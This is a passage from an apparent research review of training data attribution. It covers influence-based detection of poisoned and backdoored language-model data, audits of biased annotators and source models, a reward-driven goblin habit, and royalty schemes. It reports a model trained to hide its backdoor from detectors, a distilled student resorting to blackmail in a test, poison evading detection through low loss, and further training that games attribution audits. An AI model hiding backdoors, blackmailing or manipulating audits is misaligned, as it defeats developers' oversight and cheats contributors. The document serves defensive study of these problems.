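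A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). With the models from before the insecure-code training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so the difference in scores mostly appeared during that training. An auditor who used a different model's gradients to save computation might miss it.

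They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. To save computation, they calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model and left out the curvature. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe replies, and trained three other small models on the rest.

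This lowered the success rate of one automated attack on the models' safeguards from 48% to 37% for Qwen, 38% to 30% for Llama and 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing a random 20% didn't help. These figures are averages over three seeds per model, so they are reasonably good evidence that the scores identified data that weakened the safeguards.

But the filter removed almost 188,000 examples, so this was very different from finding a few poisoned documents. Many of the examples looked innocent, including arithmetic word problems and records of failed Python runs. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from two safety datasets, including plain refusals of illegal requests. Reddy and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that any of these features causes the harm. They suggest tracing deliberate poison as future work.

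### When nobody has seen the behavior

A careful saboteur would choose a behavior that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. The auditor then has no bad reply to use as a query.

Self-influence avoids the need for one by using each training example as its own query. It estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if that example had been absent from training:

self-influence = (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

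In the earlier data of nine 0s and one 10, the gradient of the loss is −9 for the 10 and 1 for each 0. With a curvature of 1, the self-influence of the 10 is 8.1, compared with 0.1 for each 0. Self-influence is therefore good at finding a single unusual example, such as a mislabeled picture that the model had to memorize.

Self-influence is much worse at finding poison that comes in groups. If the data consists of five 10s and five 0s, every example has a self-influence of 2.5, so none stands out. When a model is trained on 250 similar poisoned documents, each one adds little to its ability to predict the others, and the low-loss penalty shrinks their gradients further. A harmless poem in a rare language, however, could get a high score because nothing else in the data resembles it.

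Without the curvature, self-influence reduces to the squared length of the gradient. Li and colleagues used gradient length as a baseline in their backdoor test. Only 8.5% of the 500 examples with the longest gradients were poisoned, slightly fewer than with random selection.

An auditor can use datamodels to look for groups of poisoned examples by fitting one for every training example, with that example as the query. Training on one poisoned example should help the model learn the others, so the auditor looks for a group with unusually large total weight between its members. Suppose each of 250 poisoned documents raises the log-odds of the planted behavior by 0.1 on each of the others. Each weight is unremarkable alone, but the 62,250 weights add up to about 6,200.

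In 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels to detect backdoors. They assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and argued that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because a planted pattern can be statistically identical to a natural one. For example, if two hundred pages carry the same legal disclaimer, training on some of them helps a model learn the others, as it does with poisoned examples. The method also needs many training runs, and for 200 million documents the table of weights would have 4 × 10¹⁶ entries.

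Hammoudeh and Lowd designed renormalized influence to identify an attack's target. The auditor scores the training data for many possible inputs and looks for one on which a group of training examples has exceptional influence. This can reveal an attack that nobody has noticed, but only if those inputs include the target or something close to it, and they are unlikely to include a secret trigger phrase.

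Another approach compares two versions of a model. In a small experiment with a model of 33 million weights, Kowal and colleagues looked for internal features that had appeared only because of fine-tuning on backdoored data, then scored the training examples for their influence on those features. Ranking examples by these scores identified the poisoned ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.95. The method didn't use the trigger or the planted reply, but it required the earlier model and a set of clean data for comparison.

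### Checking inputs against trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for suspicious inputs instead of suspicious training examples. The auditor starts with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to work normally, and uses Bayesian influence functions to compare each new input with them. If the model handles the new input by its normal means, its loss on that input should rise and fall with its losses on the trusted inputs as the weights vary. A backdoor depends on different features of the weights, so the loss on an input that triggers one should be only weakly related to the losses on the trusted inputs.

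On language models with 2 and 8 billion weights, a randomly chosen triggered prompt looked more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one at least 98% of the time. This held even for a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that inspect activations.

In tests on image classifiers, poison was much harder to detect when it was scarce. Keenan and colleagues rated each defense on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no net benefit. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.93. At 0.1% it scored 0.63, slightly better than the best existing defense at 0.59. Even 0.1% is about 600 times the share of training tokens that Souly and colleagues poisoned in the largest model they attacked.

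The method needs no training data, so it can't identify a contributor by itself, but it could supply the query that an attribution method needs. A developer could monitor a deployed model for an input that looks anomalous, then use TracIn or a similar method to search for the training examples behind the model's reply. No one has yet tested the two steps together.

### From 5,000 examples to 200 million

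A detector that works well on a small dataset can be almost useless on a large one, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

| | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Total examples | 5,000 | 200 million |
| Poisoned examples | 250 | 250 |
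| Poisoned examples flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Clean examples flagged | about 5 | about 200,000 |
| Precision | 98% | 0.1% |

An auditor could read all 230 flagged examples in the fine-tuning set in an afternoon. Reading the flagged documents in the pretraining corpus at one per minute would take more than a year and a half of full-time work, and about 899 of every 900 would be clean. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 900,000.

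None of the small tests can establish an error rate that low. If a method flagged none of 4,750 clean examples, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.06%. That would still allow more than 120,000 false alarms in the large corpus.

Scores that separate the groups less cleanly perform much worse. Reddy and colleagues' figure of 86.5% for the Mistral model comes from a comparison with equal numbers of insecure and secure examples. At that level of separation, if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 0.1% of the secure examples would catch only about 6% of the insecure ones.

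Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to trying this. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached, scoring 200 million documents of similar length would take about nine days on the same eight GPUs, provided the gradients came from a small model.

An auditor can also use evidence besides the scores. A shared source would be a strong clue, as in the search for influential sets. If the attacker had spread the documents over hundreds of websites, a shared trigger phrase might still reveal them.

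None of these experiments recovered a small, fixed set of planted documents from a full pretraining corpus. In the RepT study, Li and colleagues used only small fine-tuning sets, and they describe pretraining data as a substantial engineering challenge. The closest large-scale result is the earlier TrackStar search, but that search was for text supporting known facts, and many of those facts probably had several supporting passages.

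### What retraining can confirm

After fine-tuning, an auditor can test a list of suspect examples by removing them and retraining the model. The test needs several random seeds and a comparison with random removals. In the backdoor test on science questions, the examples that one version of LESS selected for removal were only 11% poisoned, about the same as random choice. Removing them still lowered the attack's average success rate from 81% to 62%, with a very wide spread across the three seeds. Most likely the backdoor failed to form properly in one of the runs. An auditor who had done only that run would have concluded that the removed examples caused the backdoor.

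Removing most of the poison can be enough to stop an attack. When TracIn used the wrong answer's lead over the other choices as its measure, it missed about a quarter of the 500 poisoned examples, but removing the examples it flagged still cut the attack's success rate to 5%. A developer who only wants a safe model can therefore accept a detector with very low precision. In the 200-million-document example, removing everything flagged would discard 0.1% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100.

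Identifying the responsible documents takes more work because of the threshold. If the auditor splits the flagged documents into two random halves and retrains without one of them, about 137 poisoned documents would remain, and on the invented curve used earlier, the bad behavior would appear only about 2% of the time. Removing the other half instead would have the same effect, so both halves would look responsible even though nearly all the documents in each are harmless.

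Removing everything flagged and then restoring one group at a time works better. Restoring the 225 poisoned documents together would bring the behavior back, but restoring the other flagged documents would not. The auditor would still need a way to group the documents, such as by a shared phrase.

Each of these steps requires another pretraining run, which is unrealistic for a large model. A much smaller model could stand in for it, since roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked at every size that Souly and colleagues tried. If the small model learned the behavior only when its training data included the suspicious documents, that would show that the documents can cause the behavior. This would be strong circumstantial evidence about the large model, but it would not measure the documents' realized influence on it.

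## Audits of data sources and feedback givers

In the poisoning tests, the researchers had planted the bad examples themselves, so they could check the attribution results. An audit of real contributors starts from records of who supplied each example, and nobody knows beforehand whose influence is large. Koh and colleagues audited crowdworkers' influence on a simple classifier in this way. Most of the studies on language models concern post-training, where the contributor is often another model or a person who supplied only a choice between two replies.

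### Finding biased labels

A reward model's usual loss on a pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred reply's lead in score over the rejected one and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. As with the loss on text, the gradient is proportional to one minus that probability. This factor is 0.05 if the preferred reply leads by 3 points and 0.95 if it trails by 3. At that margin, a label that contradicts the trained model has a gradient about 20 times as large as one that agrees with it, which helps an auditor find mistakes.

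Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data, in which people had marked the more helpful reply. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer replies, imitating annotators who mistake length for quality. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B into a reward model on each version, then estimated how much each label had raised the loss on a validation set of unbiased choices. The set for length bias had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred reply was helpful and short, and the set for sycophancy had 171 in which it was helpful and objective.

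Influence functions gave a randomly chosen flipped label a worse score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, such as measuring how far a pair lay from the validation examples, reached about 60%. At equal false-alarm rates, influence functions also had a higher detection rate than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and scoring the pairs then took 92 seconds.

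These scores are good enough to choose labels for rechecking, but not to accuse anyone over a single label. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 10% of the unflipped labels would catch about 46% of those flipped for length. In this dataset, it would flag about 460 flipped labels and 1,400 unflipped ones.

Totals for each annotator could be much more reliable. At the same cutoff, an unbiased annotator with 300 labels would have about 30 flagged, give or take 5. An annotator who chose by length in 100 of the 300 would have about 66 flagged, far too many to be due to chance. But Min and colleagues didn't assign the flipped labels to particular annotators, so they didn't test this.

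Human reviewers examined the 100 unaltered labels with the worst scores for length bias and 100 random ones. They judged 47 of the worst-scoring labels wrong, compared with 13 of the random ones. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary mistakes as well as artificial ones. However, the reviewers judged 38 of the worst-scoring labels correct and called the other 15 ties.

### Honest annotators in a minority

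In the simulation, a flipped label was wrong by definition, but real annotators may prefer long replies for good reasons, such as wanting to see every step of a calculation. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the standard preference model assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. If their preferences differ, the audit can flag a difference in taste as an error.

Suppose 100 honest annotators compare the same short reply with the same detailed one. Eighty prefer the short reply and 20 the detailed one. A reward model with a single weight, the detailed reply's lead, fits these labels best by giving the detailed reply a 20% chance of winning. The influence formula then gives these estimated removal effects on the validation loss:

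| Choices in the validation set | Each label for the short reply | Each label for the detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
| All short | +0.0025 | −0.0100 |
| All detailed | −0.0100 | +0.0400 |
| 80% short, 20% detailed | 0 | 0 |

Annotators look harmful when their labels have negative estimated effects, and these estimates depend on the validation set even when the annotators' work stays the same. With the first validation set, all 20 members of the minority look harmful, and each has four times as much estimated influence as a member of the majority. With the second, the majority looks harmful. With the third, nobody appears to have any influence, because the model already matches the validation set as well as it can.

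Whoever chooses the validation set decides what counts as bias, which is sometimes reasonable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The paper calls this the extension model, since annotators extend the designers' judgment to more cases. For that purpose, a validation set labeled by the designers is the right standard. But if annotators are supposed to represent the public, a bad score may only mean that an annotator holds a minority view. An audit of the finished data also can't detect what the rejected candidates would have contributed.

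The quality of an annotator's labels may also change from hour to hour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. An annotator's total score would then combine good sessions with bad ones, so an auditor who has timestamps should total the scores by session too.

Min and colleagues also tried using influence scores to advise an annotator. They simulated an expert, "Alice", and a beginner, "Bob", who each judged replies by a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights counted verbosity against a reply. Bob, whose weights were different, labeled 8,218 pairs of replies, and Alice labeled 432. The researchers used influence scores to identify which of Bob's labels made the reward model worse at predicting Alice's choices, and a simple classifier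 used the scores to adjust Bob's weights.

The adjustment raised agreement with Alice's choices by an average of 15.8% across five versions of Bob, while two distance-based methods lowered it. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Bob is a formula, so every correction takes effect. A person would have to work out what thousands of scores imply about their own habits, and might reasonably think Alice is wrong.

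### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

The most thorough audit of real sources is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). It studies a harmful behavior that nobody deliberately introduced into OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example answers and then on 378,000 preference pairs, using direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

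Before the preference tuning, the model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. Afterward it still refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added a 50-word limit. Other formatting instructions had similar effects, and the effect was even stronger in a version with 32 billion weights.

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs in five steps:

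1. Find prompts on which the model refuses before the preference tuning and complies after it. From 8,000 generated candidates, 150 qualified.
2. Run both replies to each prompt through the earlier model and average its activations over each reply. Subtract the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful reply.
3. Average the 150 differences into one direction, called the probe.
4. For each training pair, calculate the same kind of difference, subtracting the rejected reply from the accepted one.
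5. Rank the training pairs by cosine similarity with the probe.

A pair ranks highly if choosing its accepted reply pushes the model in the same direction as the habit. This ranking measures resemblance, as RepT does, though Kowal and colleagues showed that simple probes can approximate their concept influence to first order. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a crude or insulting request and the rejected reply refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs were the reverse. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations also made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, so the probe seems to have captured this habit and not harmfulness in general.

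The researchers then changed the data, repeated the preference tuning from the earlier model, and measured harmful replies to 120 other prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving any of four source models | 84% |

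The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the data, so their influence was far larger than their share. Random removals of the same size served as a control. At this size, the probe also beat an adapted version of LESS and a ranking by GPT-5-mini, but both beat it at the smallest removal. The probe took 12 GPU-hours to rank all the pairs, compared with 128 for LESS. Removing the pairs didn't noticeably harm math or instruction following, but made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

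Swapping the labels removes 30,000 pairs that encourage the habit and adds 30,000 that discourage it. The 78% therefore measures how well a repair works. It doesn't measure the effect of removal alone, so it doesn't show how much the original labels contributed.

### Dividing the blame among 20 models

Ai2 made each pair by having several models from a pool of 20 answer a prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers, the best became the accepted reply, and a random other answer became the rejected one. When a harmful reply was accepted over a refusal, one of the models had written it, but GPT-4o had preferred it. Swapping the labels reverses GPT-4o's preference and leaves the replies unchanged, and this alone reduced the harmful behavior by 78%. A ranking of the 20 models can't show how much of the responsibility belongs to GPT-4o as the grader.

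To rank the authors, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the percentage of each model's accepted replies that were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They did this for four ways of ranking the pairs:

- similarity to the average probe;
- the highest similarity to any one of the 150 separate differences;
- GPT-5-mini's ratings of toxicity;
- GPT-5-mini's ratings of toxicity and instruction following together.

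For each ranking, they removed every pair containing a reply from any of the four models with the highest percentages, then repeated the tuning. Each ranking produced a different set of four. Removing the set chosen by highest similarity worked best, perhaps because averaging over 150 cases hides a pair that closely matches only one case.

A developer who only wants a safer model can try all four sets and keep the best, but the disagreement is a serious problem for companies whose models made one list and not another. Ranking by percentage also places small, concentrated sources higher. A model with 50 of its 1,000 accepted replies in the top group scores 5%, while one with 800 of 40,000 scores 2%, although it supplied 16 times as many suspicious replies. The percentage also ignores a model's accepted refusals, which may have discouraged the habit.

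The 84% is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report a control that removes four other models with a similar number of pairs. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, any four of them would be involved in about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 139,000, over four times as many as in the 63% result. *LoRIF* notes that deleting data also reduces the number of training updates if the number of passes over the data stays the same. The habit developed during this stage of training, so removing over a third of the pairs might have weakened it no matter which models wrote them. The 84% is also presumably the best result from the four sets, which would inflate it slightly.

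Xiao and Aranguri tested the models every 500 updates, which helps compare them at equal amounts of training. These tests don't show whether removing four other source models would have worked as well. Their experiment is strong evidence that removing sources can repair a model, but weaker evidence that those four sources caused the problem.

Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* examined Dolci, a later collection of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2, and found that tuning on it also weakened some safeguards. According to Ai2 (2026), the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs whose preferred reply encouraged compliance. It also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change auditors would be unlikely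 to think of measuring.

### When removal reveals little

A matched control can change an audit's conclusion. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) first tested several attribution methods on data with a known harmful source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and a model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

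| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Source labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Removing half the data at random reduced misalignment by a quarter. Without that control, an auditor would have credited EK-FAC with a 35% reduction, though random removal of the same amount would have achieved most of it. EK-FAC also removed more risky examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. The two methods may have left different kinds of risky advice in the data, or the difference may be due to chance, since there is only one figure for each method.

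Rosser and Lee then turned to ordinary data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, such as using bold text or telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest. This generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, whichever method they used. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model use the phrase any less. Filtering clearly reduced only one behavior, refusing harmful requests.

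Their likely explanation is that earlier training had already taught most of these behaviors, and almost any fine-tuning brought them out. A version fine-tuned only on coding problems still gave politically liberal answers and presented both sides of an argument. If that explanation is right, an audit of the fine-tuning data would cover the wrong contributors.

Removal can also miss the influence of a source that caused a behavior. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (2026) treats the teacher model in distillation as the source. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. The student often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers. These traits largely disappeared when QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers, so the teacher was responsible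 for much of them.

The researchers then looked only at the 734 prompts for which one of the competing answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when they replaced or dropped 540 role-play prompts. A plausible reason is that Gemini's thousands of other answers still taught enough of the trait, while the replacement answers taught the student something different.

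An auditor who removed only the suspicious part of Gemini's contribution would wrongly conclude that the contribution hardly mattered. Removing or replacing everything from the teacher avoids this mistake. Replacement also keeps the prompts and the amount of data the same, but its result depends on which other teacher the auditor chooses. It shows how the student would differ if the developer had used that teacher, not if those prompts had no teacher.

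### The goblins in ChatGPT

A source can also be part of the training process. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, a user-selected personality called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

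Following this clue, OpenAI compared replies with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

The reward applied only when the model was told to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. OpenAI believes the habit spread and a feedback loop then reinforced it, in which the model wrote more replies with goblins, some of these went into later fine-tuning data, and the next model learned from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

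The 66.7% measures where goblins appeared, and the 76.2% measures how often the reward favored them, not by how much. None of these percentages estimates influence. For example, GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, so Nerdy responses made up 0% of its goblin mentions, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it, including the reward's preference for creatures and the timing of the spread. To measure the reward's influence, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without it, and its account includes no such comparison. Goblin mentions did fall after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but retiring it only changed how people used GPT-5.4, which had already been trained. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered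 creature words from its training data at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how much each change mattered.

### Recording sources during training

OpenAI had to reconstruct the history of the goblins afterward. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) proposes keeping the necessary records during training. The system saves a compressed gradient for each example and records which file the example came from, so an auditor can later add up influence scores by source. Recording added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a model with 1 billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

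Nautiyal tested the source totals on tables of personal and financial records, not on language models. In these tables, a source supplies certain columns, as a credit bureau might supply an applicant's payment history. The score for a source is

source score = G × (1/p) × Σ |s|

G is the size of the query's gradient in the source's columns, and p corrects for how common the source is. The sum adds the absolute influence scores of the query's top-ranked examples that come from the source. Because the formula ignores signs, a high score shows that a source was involved but not whether it helped.

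The baseline used G alone and ignored the influence scores. The figures show roughly how often each method ranked the right source first.

| Dataset | Records | Traceprop | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,278 | 0.630 | 0.466 |
| Home Credit (loan defaults) | 307,511 | 0.567 | 0.524 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,303,607 | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Bank Marketing (telephone sales) | 45,211 | 0.481 | 0.503 |

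Influence scores helped on the first three datasets, though even the best result was wrong a third of the time. On Bank Marketing, Traceprop lost by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that was not significant after correcting for the four tests. The other three datasets combine records from separate suppliers, while Bank Marketing is a single table that Nautiyal divided into sources afterward. Nautiyal suggests that this explains the different result. Four datasets are too few to confirm it, but source scores could plausibly work badly when the boundaries between sources are artificial.

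### From scores to a measured effect

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for auditing sources:

1. Choose a behavior measure and set aside test prompts that play no part in the scoring.
2. Score every training example, keeping the signs.
3. Add up the scores by source, and record how many examples each source supplied.
4. Remove everything from the highest-ranked source and retrain with several random seeds.
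5. Do the same for other sources of similar size, using the same number of training updates.
6. Compare the results on the test prompts.

The totals in step 3 are only for choosing what to test, because influence scores don't capture interactions between examples. The matched removals show how much of the measured effect would have come from removing any similar amount of data.

For example, suppose a model gives harmful replies to 40% of the test prompts. The rate falls to 12% without the suspected source, and to an average of 31% when another source of the same size is removed instead. The removal effect is −28 percentage points, which is the right figure for a contributor who asks how the model would have turned out without its data. But removing a comparable source lowers the rate by 9 points on average, so a developer who wants to know whether this source was unusually harmful should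 look at the remaining 19.

The spread among the matched removals matters as much as their average. Suppose the auditor removes 19 other sources one at a time, and none of these removals lowers the rate as much as removing the suspected source does. If the sources are otherwise alike, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. The sources should also cover similar subjects, because a model that answered mostly math problems would be a poor control for one that answered mostly harmful requests.

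With only 20 sources, such as the models that generated OLMo 2's preference data, the auditor could skip the scoring and use leave-one-contributor-out retraining, which would take 21 tuning runs, one with all the sources and one without each. The auditor should also remove some of the models together, in case removing one has little effect because others supply similar data. Scores become necessary when there are thousands of websites or annotators and the developer can test the removal of only a few by retraining.

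## Access to the audit and incentives to shift its scores

Usually only the developer can do all of these steps, because it has the weights, the full training data and the records of who supplied what. A contributor has to trust the developer's scores or get access to some of this material. The scores are harder to trust once payment or blame depends on them, because the developer and the contributors then have reasons to change them.

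### Who could run an audit

| What the audit needs | What it is for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | scores based on gradients | the developer, or anyone if the model is open |
| Checkpoints and training logs | methods that follow the training run | the developer, if it saved them |
| Full training data | comparing contributors, and retraining | the developer |
| Provenance records | adding up scores by contributor | the developer has some, and vendors and websites have others |

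A contributor to an open-weight model can calculate gradients for its own pages, but without the rest of the training data it can't tell whether its scores are unusually high. If the model is closed, the contributor can try membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a document was in the training data. This could reveal that the developer used the document, but not how the document affected the model.

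A third party, such as a regulator or a hired auditor, depends on what the developer hands over. Besides the weights and the data, it needs records that link each example to its owner. *Content ARCs* (2025) proposes attaching such records to a model as metadata, along with licensing terms. The records would show the auditor whom to credit, but the paper describes causal attribution across billions of items as an open research problem.

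*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) points out that a lab could calculate royalties internally, without giving the public access to the attribution system. This is the simplest arrangement, but it would let the lab decide how much it owes.

### Scoring a stand-in for a closed model

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a similar model and compute attribution scores on that instead. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested this with an image classifier, a music generator and GPT-2, each trained on about 5,000 examples. They calculated TRAK scores on various stand-in models, then checked how well the scores predicted the real model's behavior when it was retrained on 50 random subsets. The table shows some of the resulting linear datamodeling scores.

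| Real model | Stand-in | Size relative to the real model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | logistic regression | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | same design | 100% | 0.46 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 52% | 0.45 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 149% | 0.29 |
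| GPT-2 | same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | a 3.7-million-weight GPT-2 | 3% | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stand-in's architecture matters more than its size, and that an outsider who knows the real model's architecture family can guess the other details. The results mostly support this, but a ResNet-18 stand-in did worse than a plain convolutional network, even though the real model is also a ResNet. Guessing nine layers for the music model instead of six also lowered the score by over a third.

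Access to the real model's outputs hardly helped. When the researchers trained the stand-ins to imitate those outputs, the scores changed by 0.03 at most. Two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients.

Most surprisingly, gradients from GPT-2 before any fine-tuning scored 0.18, slightly better than the 0.16 from the fine-tuned model, although GPT-2 had never seen the fine-tuning data. Using these gradients would save an auditor a training run, but the result also shows how little the test reveals about realized influence. The researchers acknowledge that the linear datamodeling score measures whether attribution fits models trained in the same way as the released model, and can't show whether it fits the released model itself.

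The study also assumes that the outsider has all the training data. A research group auditing an open dataset might have it, but a newspaper auditing a commercial chatbot would not.

### The case for paying by influence

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes paying musicians royalties according to their influence on the songs that an AI model generates. Unlike a one-time license fee, royalties grow with the platform's revenue and give musicians a continuing reason to create. The proposal is based on YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted music in users' videos and passes some of the revenue to the copyright owners. A generated song may contain no recognizable copy of existing music, so the researchers would estimate how much less likely the model would have been to produce it without each training piece.

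They argue that similarity is a poor substitute for influence. In a test with 28,000 transcribed pop songs, LoGra's scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the effects of retraining, while three measures of musical similarity reached 0.07 at most. Removing pieces that had high influence scores but sounded unlike a generated song also made the model significantly less likely to produce that song. If payments were based on similarity, the owners of those pieces would get nothing.

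Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) make another proposal, based on the Shapley value, in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They argue that using high-quality data and sharing the revenue would benefit developers and data owners more than excluding the data would. Their method requires training on many combinations of sources, so they expect it to work best with a handful of large owners.

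One test shows a problem with dividing a fixed sum. The researchers asked an image model for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, although neither brand was among the four whose owners were due payment. The four owners' shares came out nearly equal. The researchers consider this sensible because no owner gets an unfair advantage, but it means four companies would split the payment for an output that had little to do with any of them.

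The top-k rule is simpler. For each output, the auditor ranks all the training examples by influence score, and the owners of the k highest-ranked examples split the payment equally among those examples. Over T outputs, a contributor's share is

share = (1/T) Σⱼ (number of its examples in the top k for output j) / k

Paying only the top k examples avoids relying on small influence scores, which are especially unreliable. But the cutoff is harsh. If k is 1,000, the example ranked 1,000th earns as much as the one ranked first, and the 1,001st earns nothing. Because the rule ignores the size of the effects, it also pays k examples even if none of them mattered much.

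The choice of k can matter as much as the scores. When Deng and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated songs, the best-paid 1% of training pieces received 60% of the money with k at 1 and 2.6% with k at 500.

### Further training that lowers authors' pay

A developer pays less if the top places in the audit's ranking go to data that it owns or can use for free. In the workshop paper *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could produce such a ranking without any interference in the audit. The auditor had the authentic data and the model that wrote the text, and used a method that the developer could neither inspect nor query.

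The model was tiny, with about 11 million weights, and was trained on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. In each of five versions of the experiment, the researchers treated 15 of the books as belonging to authors who were due payment and the other five as free. They applied the top-k rule with k set to 1,000. The table shows the authors' share of each dollar and two measures of what the model could still do.

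| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' books | Style matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68% | 67% |
| On the authors' books | 65 cents | 67 cents | 61% | 82% |
| On the authors' books, while unlearning the free ones | 26 cents | 60 cents | 48% | 82% |

On its own, further training on the authors' books cut their pay by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. Combining it with unlearning, which makes a model worse at predicting chosen text, cut their pay by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The worst-hit author lost 89% under TRAK.

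The general reason is that gradient-based scores penalize text with low loss, which also makes successful poison look unimportant. A text's gradients shrink as the model learns it and grow as the model forgets it, so payments shift toward text the model has learned less well. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a related finding, that a few examples with large gradients can rank as the most influential for almost any output.

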